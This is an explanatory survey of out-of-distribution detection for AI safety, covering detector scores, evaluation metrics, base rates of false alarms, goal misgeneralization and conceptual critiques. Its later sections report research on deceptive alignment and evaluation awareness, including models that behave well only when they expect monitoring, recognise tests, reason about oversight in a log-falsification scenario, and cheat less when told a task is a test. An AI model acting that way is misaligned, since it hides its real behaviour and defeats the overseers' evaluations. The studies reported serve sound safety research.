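# Out-of-distribution detection for AI safety: concepts, methods and obstacles

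## What out-of-distribution means and how a detector is built

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike the data on which a machine learning system was trained. The system's performance on its training data is evidence of how it will handle a new input only to the extent that the input resembles those data. An OOD detector is an additional component, often a small calculation on top of the trained model, that gives a warning when an input seems unlike the training data. Some researchers study which differences from training matter, when they can be detected, and what a warning should lead to. Others build detectors and measure their performance on test data.

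### The training distribution and how it shifts

Suppose an engineer trains an image classifier on photographs of cats and dogs, and someone then gives it a picture of an airplane. The classifier will still answer "cat" or "dog", because it can only divide its probability between those two labels, and nothing forces the division to be even. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* to point out that the classifier may even answer with high confidence. If the airplane picture contains features that separate cats from dogs in the training photographs, the classifier will treat them as evidence for one animal or the other, as it always does.

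The *training distribution* is the probability distribution that the training examples are assumed to come from. It is an idealisation, because the engineer has only a folder of photographs and imagines a process behind them (these pet owners, these cameras, this kind of light) that could have produced more. Under that process, a labrador on a sofa is likely, a hairless cat at night is unlikely, and an airplane is almost impossible. An input is *in-distribution* if it comes from the training distribution and *out-of-distribution* if it comes from a different one. *Distribution shift* is a change in the data or the environment between training and use.

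Language models are trained in more than one stage, so a claim that a conversation is OOD needs to specify the stage. Developers first train a model on a large body of text (pretraining), then train it further on how to behave, using data that includes examples of safe and unsafe conduct. A conversation can resemble the pretraining text but differ from anything in the later training data. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) built a collection of tests for such cases, called MOOD, in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They acknowledge that not all of their test conversations are OOD relative to pretraining, but count them as OOD because they kept those kinds of failure out of the later safety data.

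Researchers usually divide shifts into two kinds. In a *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs *x* changes but the correct answer *y* for any given *x* stays the same, as when the same dogs appear under different lighting, out of focus, or in a cartoon. A *semantic shift* introduces kinds of things for which the model has no correct label, such as the airplane. Many real cases combine both, such as a fox in front of an infrared camera. A change in the correct answer for the same input fits neither category. For example, a clinic may revise its definition of a disease, so that the same scan now calls for a different diagnosis. If the scans themselves look the same as before, a detector that examines only the scans cannot detect the change.

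### From input to response

A detector starts from an input, which for the cat-dog classifier is one image. For a language model, it can be a whole conversation, including the model's replies. The replies matter because an ordinary request can receive a very strange answer. Some of MOOD's test sets contain failures with unusual prompts, and others contain failures in which ordinary prompts are paired with unusual responses.

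The detector computes an *OOD score* *S(x)* from the input *x*. The score is a single number that is higher the less the input looks like the training data. Some authors reverse the direction, so readers have to check which convention a paper uses. A simple score for the cat-dog classifier is one minus its largest class probability. A photograph that gets 98% for "dog" scores 0.02, and one that gets 55% for "dog" scores 0.45.

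To turn the score *S(x)* into a decision, someone has to pick a threshold *λ*, and the detector raises an alarm whenever *S(x)* reaches it. In-distribution data is the natural choice for setting the threshold, because nobody has collected the unfamiliar cases that matter most. Feng and colleagues use 2,160 safe conversations from the same source as their training data and set the threshold so that only 1% of them, about 22, score above it. A number of earlier methods were instead tuned on samples of the same OOD data later used to test them. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large comparison of detectors for image classifiers, lists this among the field's erroneous practices because it makes results look better than they are.

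An alarm means only that the input scored higher than nearly all of the familiar ones. The input may be harmless, and the model might have handled it well. Feng and colleagues therefore pair the OOD detector with a *guard model*, a classifier trained to judge whether a conversation is safe, and take a weighted sum of the two scores. They also test the combination on harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili, which are unfamiliar to the detectors but should not raise an alarm.

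When the detector flags an input, the system or its developer has to respond. A developer can block the model's reply or send the conversation to a human reviewer. A self-driving car can warn the driver and hand over control, which is the standard example in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey of the field by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021). A robot can switch to a *fallback policy*, a simple course of action, such as stopping, that its designers assume is safe when the system is unsure. The detector does not determine which response is right, and even a good detector may protect nobody if the response is bad.

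### What the task is not

OOD detection is easily confused with *outlier detection*, but the two differ. The hairless cat is an outlier because it comes from a part of the training distribution with few examples. If such cats keep appearing at their usual rate, the distribution hasn't shifted. The survey by Yang and colleagues also stresses a difference in procedure. An outlier detector receives a complete collection of observations and picks out those that differ markedly from the majority, whereas an OOD detector learns from one collection and then judges new inputs as they arrive. A distribution can also shift without producing outliers. If nine out of ten incoming photographs are suddenly labradors, the distribution has shifted but no single photograph is odd, so a detector that scores inputs one at a time will miss the change.

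Being OOD is also different from being hard to label. A photograph of a cat and a dog side by side should leave the classifier undecided, though it may be as typical of the training data as any other. The classifier may be quite confident about the airplane, even though the airplane is OOD. Li and colleagues distinguish *label uncertainty*, doubt about which of the known labels is correct, from *OOD uncertainty*, doubt about whether the input belongs with the training data at all. The simple score above measures label uncertainty and is used as a stand-in for OOD uncertainty, which sometimes works.

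Detection can conflict with *generalization*, which means answering correctly despite a shift. Zhang and colleagues want a classifier to label a blurry picture of a dog as a dog, and they count an alarm on that picture as a mistake by the detector. On this view, a detector should react to semantic shift and tolerate covariate shift. But the survey allows exceptions, such as medical image classification, where the designers may prefer a system that refuses anything even slightly unlike its training data. Which differences should count is disputed, and anyone who measures a detector's performance takes a position through their choice of test data.

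### Origins

Statisticians looked for anomalous observations long before deep networks existed, at first mostly to discard them before computing an average or fitting a line. In 1986 Dorothy Denning proposed using anomaly detection to catch intruders in computer systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) listed robustness to distributional change as one of five research problems about accidents. In this problem, a model learns from a distribution *p₀* and then has to work on a different distribution *p\**. Amodei and colleagues wanted the model to perform well on *p\** often, and to recognize when it performs badly. One of their examples is a cleaning robot that has never encountered a pet and tries to wash one with soap. They also asked what should happen after a detection, and noted that there may not be enough time to ask a human for help.

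A few months later, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) published *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the phrase "out-of-distribution detection" and with showing how to evaluate such detectors. Their method uses the softmax, the function that turns a classifier's raw outputs into probabilities summing to one. It takes the largest of these probabilities and treats a low value as a warning. They tested this number on two separate tasks, predicting that the classifier has made an error and predicting that an example comes from a different distribution. A network for recognising handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, so the number was worthless as a measure of confidence. But real digits tended to get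 even higher values, and a randomly chosen digit scored higher than a randomly chosen patch of noise about 90% of the time.

### Measuring a detector

That last figure is an AUROC, the field's most common measure. It is easiest to understand through two simpler quantities.

*Recall* is the share of the inputs a detector should flag that it does flag. In most work on images, it should flag every OOD input. For Feng and colleagues, it should flag unsafe conversations, so flagging one that is merely strange doesn't improve recall. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags, and it depends on which harmless inputs are tested. The 1% in MOOD refers to familiar, safe conversations. The rate on unfamiliar ones can be quite different, which is why the Swahili set exists.

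Lowering the threshold raises recall and the false alarm rate together. If one plots the first against the second for every possible threshold, the result is the ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic"), and the AUROC is the area under it. This area has a convenient meaning:

AUROC = P( *S*(random OOD input) > *S*(random in-distribution input) )

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For example, suppose three familiar inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two OOD inputs score 0.3 and 0.9. The OOD input scores higher in five of the six pairs of one familiar and one OOD input, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC is appealing because it doesn't require choosing a threshold. But a system in use runs at one particular threshold, and two detectors with the same AUROC can behave very differently there.

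In the OOD literature, *FPR@95* usually means the share of OOD inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. It measures performance at that single threshold, and lower is better. Although FPR stands for "false positive rate", the metric measures how often the detector misses OOD inputs.

Papers disagree on which class is "positive", so the meaning of "false positive" varies. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the benchmark mentioned above, treats in-distribution inputs as positive, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector misses. Its successor, by Zhang and colleagues, treats OOD inputs as positive, so a false positive is an in-distribution input that the detector flags. Both report a metric called FPR@95. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark of medical images, also treats OOD inputs as positive,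 but defines FPR@95 as the false positive rate when the detector classifies 95% of in-distribution data correctly. Read literally, that rate is always 5%, because the false positives are the remaining in-distribution inputs, so the intended metric is presumably the usual miss rate. In work on monitoring language models, such as that of Feng and colleagues, a false positive is a safe conversation that the monitor flags. A reader who brings this meaning to a paper that treats in-distribution inputs as positive will mistake missed OOD inputs for false alarms. AUROC avoids this problem because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, it stays the same if the positive class is swapped and the sign of the score is reversed.

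### How many alarms are real

None of these measures gives the proportion of alarms that are genuine, because that also depends on how common dangerous cases are. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are dangerous, and its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%. The monitor catches 90 of the dangerous conversations, but it also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which adds 9,999 false alarms. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are genuine, which is less than 1%.

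Better recall would hardly help, because a monitor that caught all 100 dangerous conversations would still produce 9,999 false alarms, and less than 1% of its alarms would be real. The false alarm rate matters much more. At the FPR@95 operating point, where the detector rejects one familiar input in twenty, there would be roughly 50,000 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real at the original recall, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless conversation in 11,000. A rate that low is difficult to measure, because a calibration set the size of MOOD's would be expected to contain fewer than one conversation above the threshold. The calculation also understates the number of false alarms, because it applies the 1% rate to all harmless traffic, some of which will be unfamiliar and so more likely to be flagged.

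Hendrycks and Gimpel cautioned that AUROC is not ideal when one class is far more common than the other. They added a second measure, the area under the curve that plots *precision* (the share of alarms that are real) against recall. A detector that guesses at random scores 0.5 on AUROC whatever the base rate, but on the second measure it scores roughly the base rate, which is 0.0001 in the invented example.

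Whether 10,000 alarms are too many depends on what each one leads to. If a person has to spend two minutes reading every flagged conversation, the review takes about 336 hours for 90 real cases. If an alarm only triggers a slower, more careful automatic check, the same detector might be well worth using.

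## Why unfamiliar situations are dangerous for capable systems

Tolerating false alarms makes sense only if unfamiliar situations lead to harm. Benjamin Plaut, a researcher at UC Berkeley, argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that they often do. Developers would presumably not release a system that behaved badly in training, so if a released system behaves badly in use, the likely cause is some difference between the two settings. Plaut calls this argument simplified and lists exceptions.

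### From shift to harm

A distribution shift causes harm only if several things happen in sequence. The system meets a situation that differs enough from its training that what it learned no longer leads to the right action. It acts instead of stopping, and nobody prevents or repairs the resulting damage in time.

Unfamiliar situations often lead to no harm. Almost every conversation with a chatbot is new in some respect, and most go fine. After an accident, an investigator can always find some way in which the situation differed from training, so finding one is weak evidence of the cause. To blame distribution shift, the investigator has to show that the system would have behaved well without it.

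One of Plaut's examples comes close to showing this. Neural networks trained to detect pneumonia on one hospital's X-rays did worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on new X-rays from the original one. The networks and the task were the same in both tests, so the change of hospital is the obvious explanation. Another example is weaker evidence because it involves a collision with several causes. US accident investigators found that one of them was a self-driving car's inability to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk.

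Some shifts are deliberate. A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to make a language model do what its developers trained it to refuse. It works when the refusals the model learned from its safety training examples don't extend to the attacker's unusual wording. Plaut counts this as an adversarial distribution shift.

He also gives two important exceptions, in which a system fails without any distribution shift. Developers sometimes see a failure in training and decide to accept it, and sometimes a failure is too rare for them to see. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in a million ordinary conversations. A developer who tests it on 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing the failure. After release, 100 million conversations would produce about 100 dangerous answers even without a shift, and there would be no particular reason to expect an OOD detector to flag them.

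Several agents can also cause harm together even when each behaves safely on its own, as when two delivery robots wait for each other in a doorway and block a fire exit. Adding agents is a kind of shift, but neither robot has generalized badly. Plaut also sets aside the technical problems behind privacy, which he considers largely unrelated to shift. For example, a model that has memorized someone's phone number can reveal it in an ordinary conversation. The argument therefore supports the claim that shift is a common cause of failure, though not the only one, and that testing under familiar conditions will tend to miss it.

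### Losing competence and keeping it

In an unfamiliar situation, a system can become incompetent, as the pneumonia networks did, or it can stay competent but pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) calls the first failure *capability misgeneralization* and the second *goal misgeneralization*. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) contains the best-known demonstration of the second. A video-game agent was trained on levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end, and when the coin was moved, the agent still ran skilfully to the right.

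*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) defines the failure in terms of behaviour. In the new setting, the model still has the capabilities it would need to achieve the intended goal, but its behaviour fits some other goal instead. Nobody noticed during training because its behaviour then fitted both goals.

Goal misgeneralization is usually more worrying than a loss of capability. A robot that can't find its way around a strange building will probably bump into a wall and stop, but one that has kept its skills will open doors and get around obstacles on the way to the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization "might be more dangerous" because a capable agent can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. Capability failures can still kill, as when a car fails to recognise a pedestrian. The ranking holds best for systems that can plan and have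 many possible actions.

Ordinary improvements may not help with a wrong goal either. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans by predicting what will follow from each action and scoring the predicted outcomes. Better predictions make the agent less clumsy in new situations. But if the scores are systematically biased, better predictions also make it more effective at bringing about outcomes that it wrongly scores as good. A developer who sees the agent handle new situations more smoothly could therefore be seeing it get better at pursuing either the right goal or a wrong one.

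It is tempting to hope that the agent will at least be less confident when its training no longer applies. A small invented example shows why it may not be. Suppose a delivery robot decides whether to hand over a parcel by looking at two features: *c* is 1 if a customer is present and *d* is 1 if the robot is at a front door. It hands over the parcel with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *w₁c* + *w₂d* − 4.

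In training, every front door has a customer waiting, and customers wait nowhere else, so *c* and *d* are always equal. Any weights that add up to 8 therefore give the same behaviour: 98% when both features are present and 2% when both are absent. The robots behave differently from one another when only one feature is present, for example at a front door where nobody is waiting.

| Weights (*w₁*, *w₂*) | Hands over in training, customer at door | Hands over at an empty doorstep |
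|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | 98% | 2% |
| 4, 4 | 98% | 50% |
| 0, 8 | 98% | 98% |

Only the robot that relies equally on customers and doors becomes unsure. The robot that learned to look for customers is confident and right. The one that learned to look for doors is wrong but stays confident, because nothing it relies on has changed. The developer can't tell from training performance which of the three robots they have, and a detector that flags low confidence will catch only the robot that relies on both features.

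### The coffee robot

The delivery robot's designers know what it should do on an empty doorstep, but sometimes the training data don't determine the right action. Plaut imagines a robot that learns to make coffee on a work surface that holds only mugs and ingredients. In use, it finds a vase there. Everything in its training is compatible with breaking the vase being bad, good or neutral.

More training of the same kind wouldn't help. Take two hypotheses about what the robot's owner wants, one on which breaking vases is bad and one on which it is neutral. No vase ever appears in the data, so the data are equally probable under both, and by Bayes' rule

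P(bad | data) / P(neutral | data) = P(bad) / P(neutral).

If the robot made a million more cups of coffee on an empty counter, the ratio would stay at its starting value. What the robot does about the vase depends on other factors, such as the design of the network or earlier training on other data.

That last possibility is the best reply to the example. A robot built on a language model has been pretrained on plenty of text about people who mind when their vases get broken, so relative to pretraining, the question may have a clear answer. Plaut claims only that the robot can't tell "without additional information", and pretraining supplies some. The robot may still not know whether the object on the counter is an heirloom or something the owner has put out for the bin. Even if it knows its owner would be upset, it may knock the vase over if later training rewarded it only for coffee.

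### Alternatives to detecting the shift

Plaut uses the example to argue that developers should expect distribution shifts, detect them, and make the system cautious when they occur. He considers several alternatives and thinks each is worth pursuing but none is enough.

A developer could train on a much wider range of situations, including ones with vases. Plaut thinks such training is likely to help, and one of his examples supports this. Face classifiers trained on a racially balanced dataset did better overall, and more evenly across groups, than identical classifiers trained mostly on Caucasian faces. But he argues that nobody can cover every situation in a sufficiently general environment, and that the world keeps changing, so a system will eventually meet something that wasn't possible when it was trained. A defender of broad training can answer that it only needs to leave gaps small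 enough for the system to generalize across, and that the developer can add new cases as they turn up. This is a good answer when early mistakes do little harm, but if the first mistake is irreparable, the developer adds the new case too late to prevent it.

Another hope is that the system will always generalize correctly, but Plaut objects that when the available information is compatible with opposite actions, a system can only pick the right one by luck. Models do often handle cases beyond their training data, and the reply based on pretraining suggests that they will handle more of them as their background knowledge grows. One could say that the correct way to generalize to an ambiguous case is to notice the ambiguity and hold back, but this is what Plaut proposes.

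Constant supervision would catch harmful actions before they happen, without removing the distribution shift that causes them. Human supervisors become impractical as the number of systems grows, and they may be too slow to check each action even if every system had its own. An AI supervisor is fast enough but may itself misgeneralize. It can still help because the two systems can fail in different situations. If an agent proposes a harmful action once in 1,000 decisions and its supervisor independently misses one in ten of those, a harmful action gets through only once in 10,000 decisions. But the failures may not be independent, since a situation that causes the agent to fail may well cause a supervisor with similar training to fail too.

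Plaut prefers agents that recognise when they are in an unfamiliar situation and ask for help. His objection to AI supervisors also applies here, because the ability to recognise unfamiliar situations must itself generalize to them. But recognition may be an easier problem, since the coffee robot doesn't have to work out whether the vase matters, only that its training never dealt with one.

### When the model notices first

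This assumes that the agent would ask for help if it noticed something was wrong. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking. He says his approach is meant for use in training a cooperative agent, not for catching an uncooperative one after release.

The hard case is *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well in training because it expects this to serve a different goal later. Such a model would have to understand that its developers are watching and that its behaviour affects what they do with it. It would also need some way to tell when they stop watching. Plaut describes the change from supervised to unsupervised conditions as the distribution shift that activates the deception.

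He describes it this way because a model's "true internal goal" isn't directly observable and may not even be a coherent notion, whereas one can ask whether its good behaviour carries over from one setting to another. He acknowledges the drawback that this description puts a system that tries to be safe and fails in the same category as one that isn't trying.

With deceptive alignment, the model may detect a shift that its developers miss. The coffee robot may not register that a vase is new, and a developer's detector might detect it first. A deceptive model looks for signs that it has moved from testing to real use, while its inputs may look ordinary to its developers. A request to tidy up some code can be identical in both settings. A detector that reads only the request cannot tell them apart, because the relevant difference is in the model's prediction about who will check the result.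 Researchers are trying to get around this problem by looking for such deception in a model's internal mechanisms.

A model whose good behaviour depends on expecting to be monitored may misbehave whenever it thinks it is unmonitored, even if it is wrong. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) make this point in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published on OpenAI's alignment research blog. In their example, a model in a setting with sensitive data might infer that nobody logs its actions.

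### Measuring whether models can tell tests from real use

Researchers can't easily measure a hidden goal, but they can measure *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise tests. The kind of deception just described requires this ability, but an honest model may also notice that a scenario looks contrived, so evaluation awareness isn't evidence of a hidden goal.

The most direct way to measure whether a model can tell tests from real use is to ask it. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from. The score was the share of answers pointing to a test. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, where 0.5 would be chance. For each of the three companies with closed models, the newest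 model did best. *EvalDetectBench* treats direct questioning as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted, but it also assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The transcripts of real use come from public sources, and about 11% of the variation in their scores depended on which model had written them.

The result also depends heavily on how realistic the tests are. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a close imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which the researchers built by studying the requests it sends. They took tasks from their institute's real use of the assistant, ran them through the imitation, and asked models to pick out the test from pairs of real and simulated transcripts. Most models did worse than chance, and the best reached 62%. But when the task gave the model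 an opportunity to sabotage safety research, models again found the simulated transcripts more test-like than real ones.

Souly and colleagues think some of this may be unavoidable. The behaviour that worries them occurs in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet do in real use, so a well-informed model has good reason to suspect a test. This makes the shift hard to remove by testing more, because the more extreme the situation a developer wants to check, the easier it is for the model to guess that it isn't real.

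Models sometimes say, without being asked, that they might be in a test. In the sabotage study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before answering, and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked such remarks during the training of OpenAI's o3, using scenarios from a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. They looked at a period of training aimed purely at capabilities, before the model had received any safety training or been trained on alignment scenarios. Over that period, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, while the share on capability tests stayed at zero.

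Counting remarks misses any case in which a model notices a test but doesn't mention it. In one scenario about falsifying logs, the share of samples in which o3 reasoned about oversight and grading fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between that stage and release, while its misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or to keep quiet about the oversight.

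In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) tested whether six open-weight models recognise evaluations without saying so. They compared each model's internal activity on prompts announcing a real user with its activity on prompts announcing an AI evaluator, and used the difference as a scale. At each model's best layer, the scale separated real chat prompts from an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the benchmark contained no sign that it had noticed a test. The scale may partly reflect differences in style between chats and benchmark questions, so 0.7 is modest evidence of awareness, but it is enough to make a model's silence a poor guide to whether it has noticed a test. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic says in its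 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests, and understand how they are monitored, better than its researchers believe.

There is less evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being tested, some misbehaviour increased modestly, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, according to a passage quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic also reported that the later Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use internally, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

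Newer models may respond more strongly to the belief that they are being tested. Anthropic's investigators judged that this belief had shaped a substantive choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports these figures and objects that Anthropic gives little idea of whether the choices made the model look safer or by how much. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the direction of the effect in a small experiment, using a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Adding one line saying that the environment was a test of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on a single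 task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Models do not always behave better when they recognise a test, so developers cannot read every test result as a best case. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study, published by OpenAI in November 2026, that compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, even though they were far more likely to say they were being tested there (57.0% to 83.7% of cases, against 4.6% to 23.5% in real use).

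Success seemed to depend on the model's guess about the purpose of the test. When the model correctly guessed that it should respect the warning, it succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its input, success fell to 22.8%, presumably because it took the genuine warning for a trick. The matching between test cases and real ones was approximate, and six models are a small sample. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing models even though it did not accurately predict how often each would respect a warning.

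## Conceptual analyses: which differences from training should count

Some differences from training matter even when the inputs look the same, as they can in tests and real use, while others, such as a little blur, may not matter. Anyone building a detector therefore has to decide which differences it should flag. Conceptual work on OOD detection addresses this decision, including which training data to compare against and what the detector is for. Work on methods mostly starts after that decision. Researchers take a set of familiar inputs and a set of unfamiliar ones as given, and look for a score that separates them better than earlier scores.

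### A working detector that misses the danger

An online discussion, *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, shows how a method can succeed on its own terms and still fail to protect anyone. One commenter proposes that a robot should shut down in a controlled way whenever it leaves its training distribution. It would notice this with an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses each input into a short code and then tries to rebuild the input from the code. If *E* is the compressing step and *D* the rebuilding step, the OOD score is the size of the difference between the input and the rebuilt version:

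*S(x)* = ‖*x* − *D*(*E*(*x*))‖

In the commenter's example, a factory robot drops a part, goes after it and opens the emergency exit. The autoencoder has learned to compress factory scenes, so it reconstructs the daylight, sky and buildings outside poorly. The score passes the threshold, and a simpler controller stops the robot. A researcher who tested this detector on indoor and outdoor scenes would probably report an excellent AUROC.

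Another commenter replies with a different case, in which a new machine with its own AI arrives on the factory floor. The robot has never worked next to another AI, so this change could lead to goal misgeneralization. But the machine may look and move enough like the others that the autoencoder compresses it well and raises no alarm. The autoencoder might even give it nearly the same code as a familiar machine, though the robot should treat the two differently.

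The first commenter suggests an additional check in which the robot predicts its next sensor readings, adds up its prediction errors over time, and shuts down if the total becomes unusually high. This would help if the new machine did something the robot hadn't predicted, but not if the robot predicted the machine correctly and then pursued the wrong goal. The second commenter suspects that "off-distribution" is not quite the right concept for this purpose.

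### Why "a different distribution" is too broad

Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise the standard definition of OOD data, which they call "difference-in-distribution". One problem is that almost everything satisfies it. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, point out that a self-driving car's training set mixes images from many trips in all kinds of weather, while a single trip probably has only one kind. The car's inputs on that trip therefore come from a different distribution than its training images, even if the trip is completely ordinary. A detector that applied the definition strictly would raise an alarm on every drive.

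Another problem is that a single input could have come from many distributions. A photograph of a labrador in the snow could come from a collection of pet photographs, of winter scenes, or of pictures taken at a ski resort. Suppose snow appears in one in 1,000 photographs from the training distribution and in half of those from the resort. A snowy photograph is then 500 times as likely under the resort's distribution. But if only one incoming photograph in 10,000 comes from the resort and the rest come from the training distribution, a snowy one has about a 5% chance of being from the resort.

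Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) explain in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* why it is difficult to draw a boundary around the training data instead. They cite earlier work showing that, for images, even ordinary test data lie outside an obvious candidate, the *convex hull* (the region that contains every weighted average of the training examples). They conclude that only the training examples themselves are unambiguously in-distribution.

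They also show that a shift can be gradual. Their classifier sorts small images into ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks, and is right on 93.7% of the original test images. When they brighten the images, accuracy falls to 80.4% at a factor of 2, 55.2% at a factor of 3 and 37.9% at a factor of 4, with no obvious point at which the images become OOD.

Guérin and colleagues mention a less ambiguous definition, under which a set of images is OOD if the model's accuracy on it falls below a level the user chooses. With a level of 75%, the images brightened by a factor of 2 are still in-distribution and those brightened by a factor of 3 are OOD. This definition would help a developer notice that a system is getting worse. But it applies only to sets, so a robot can't use it to decide whether to trust its classifier on a single image.

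### Four types of OOD data

Farquhar and Gal divide OOD data into four types, which the cat-dog classifier can illustrate. Blurring all its test photographs would produce a *transformed distribution*. Photographs of cats and dogs from another country would form a *related distribution*, since they have a lot in common with the originals but nobody made them by altering those originals. A *complement distribution* would contain whatever is neither a cat nor a dog, such as airplanes. A *synthetic distribution* is one that someone constructs, for example by asking an image generator for cats and dogs.

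They worry that people will think they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. Experiments on text support this concern. Arora, Huang and He (2021) compared two families of detectors on 14 pairs of familiar and OOD datasets. The first relies on the classifier's confidence, and the second estimates how probable the text is. The second consistently worked better when the background of the text had shifted, and worse when its meaning had. Both generally failed on "challenge data", so Arora and colleagues call for an explicit definition of OOD examples whenever researchers compare detectors.

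Rankings of image detectors are unstable too. *OOD Detection Methods are Inconsistent across Datasets* (2021) compared *Mahalanobis*, a detector based on distances between a network's internal features, with *ODIN*, which is based on the network's output probabilities. Mahalanobis did better on 12 of 16 pairs of datasets, but on only 3 of the 16 with a tenth of the training data. To choose a detector, a developer needs to know what the system will be used for, and a leaderboard based on other people's datasets may not help much.

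In *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville object to the common practice of using an entirely different dataset as the OOD data. They think the OOD inputs that matter in practice are those that differ in meaning, given a specified context. For example, a bird classifier is more likely to be given a photograph of an unknown bird than one of a house number, even though the house number is an easy test.

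### Flagging mistakes instead of novelty

Guérin and colleagues think researchers should stop using novelty as the target. What matters for safety, they argue, is whether the model is wrong. Let *f(x)* be the model's answer to an input *x*, and Ω*(x)* the correct answer. The model's scope is the set of inputs that it gets right:

*D_f* = { *x* : *f(x)* = Ω*(x)* }

*Out-of-model-scope* (OMS) detection means flagging inputs outside this set. Two networks trained on the same data can have different scopes, even though the ideal OOD detector would be the same for both.

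The two targets agree on some inputs and disagree on others:

| Input | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Both ideal detectors accept it | The ideal OOD detector accepts a mistake |
| New | The ideal OOD detector rejects a good answer | Both ideal detectors reject it |

A familiar input that the model gets wrong threatens safety, because the detector doesn't flag it. Flagging a new input that the model gets right only reduces *availability*, the system's readiness to do its job. This second kind of error can't occur when the new input belongs to a new class, since a cat-dog classifier has no correct label for an airplane.

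Guérin and colleagues then measured how often the targets differ. They treated three image datasets as familiar and paired each with nine OOD sets. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier fail. They used two networks for each pair, giving 54 test cases.

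They first simulated a perfect OOD detector by looking up which dataset each image came from, and counted how many of the networks' mistakes it would have caught. In the 18 cases with new classes, the median share of mistakes it caught was below 93%. It did worse on altered images and adversarial attacks, where it also rejected many correct answers. Better OOD detection could not have improved these results, because the simulated detector already identified every image correctly as familiar or OOD.

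The share of mistakes that a perfect OOD detector catches depends heavily on how many of the test images belong to new classes. Suppose a classifier is right on 93.7% of familiar images and is tested on 10,000 of them, along with 10,000 images of new classes. It makes 630 mistakes on the familiar images and 10,000 on the new ones, so the detector catches 94% of all mistakes. With only 100 new images, the same detector catches 100 of 730 mistakes, or about 14%. New classes are presumably much rarer in most real systems than in a benchmark, so the result of Guérin and colleagues may understate the problem.

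A defender of OOD detection can reply that the developer can measure the classifier's 6.3% error rate on familiar images before release and decide whether it is acceptable. Nobody can measure the error rate on images that nobody has thought of collecting, so warnings are most needed there. This is a good reply when the known error rate is tolerable, but 6.3% is probably too high for a drone choosing where to land.

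The choice of target also affects which detector looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors across the 54 cases. One of them, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the internal features of the training images and rejects any image whose features fall outside them. It clearly caught the largest share of mistakes, but it didn't stand out as much at catching OOD images.

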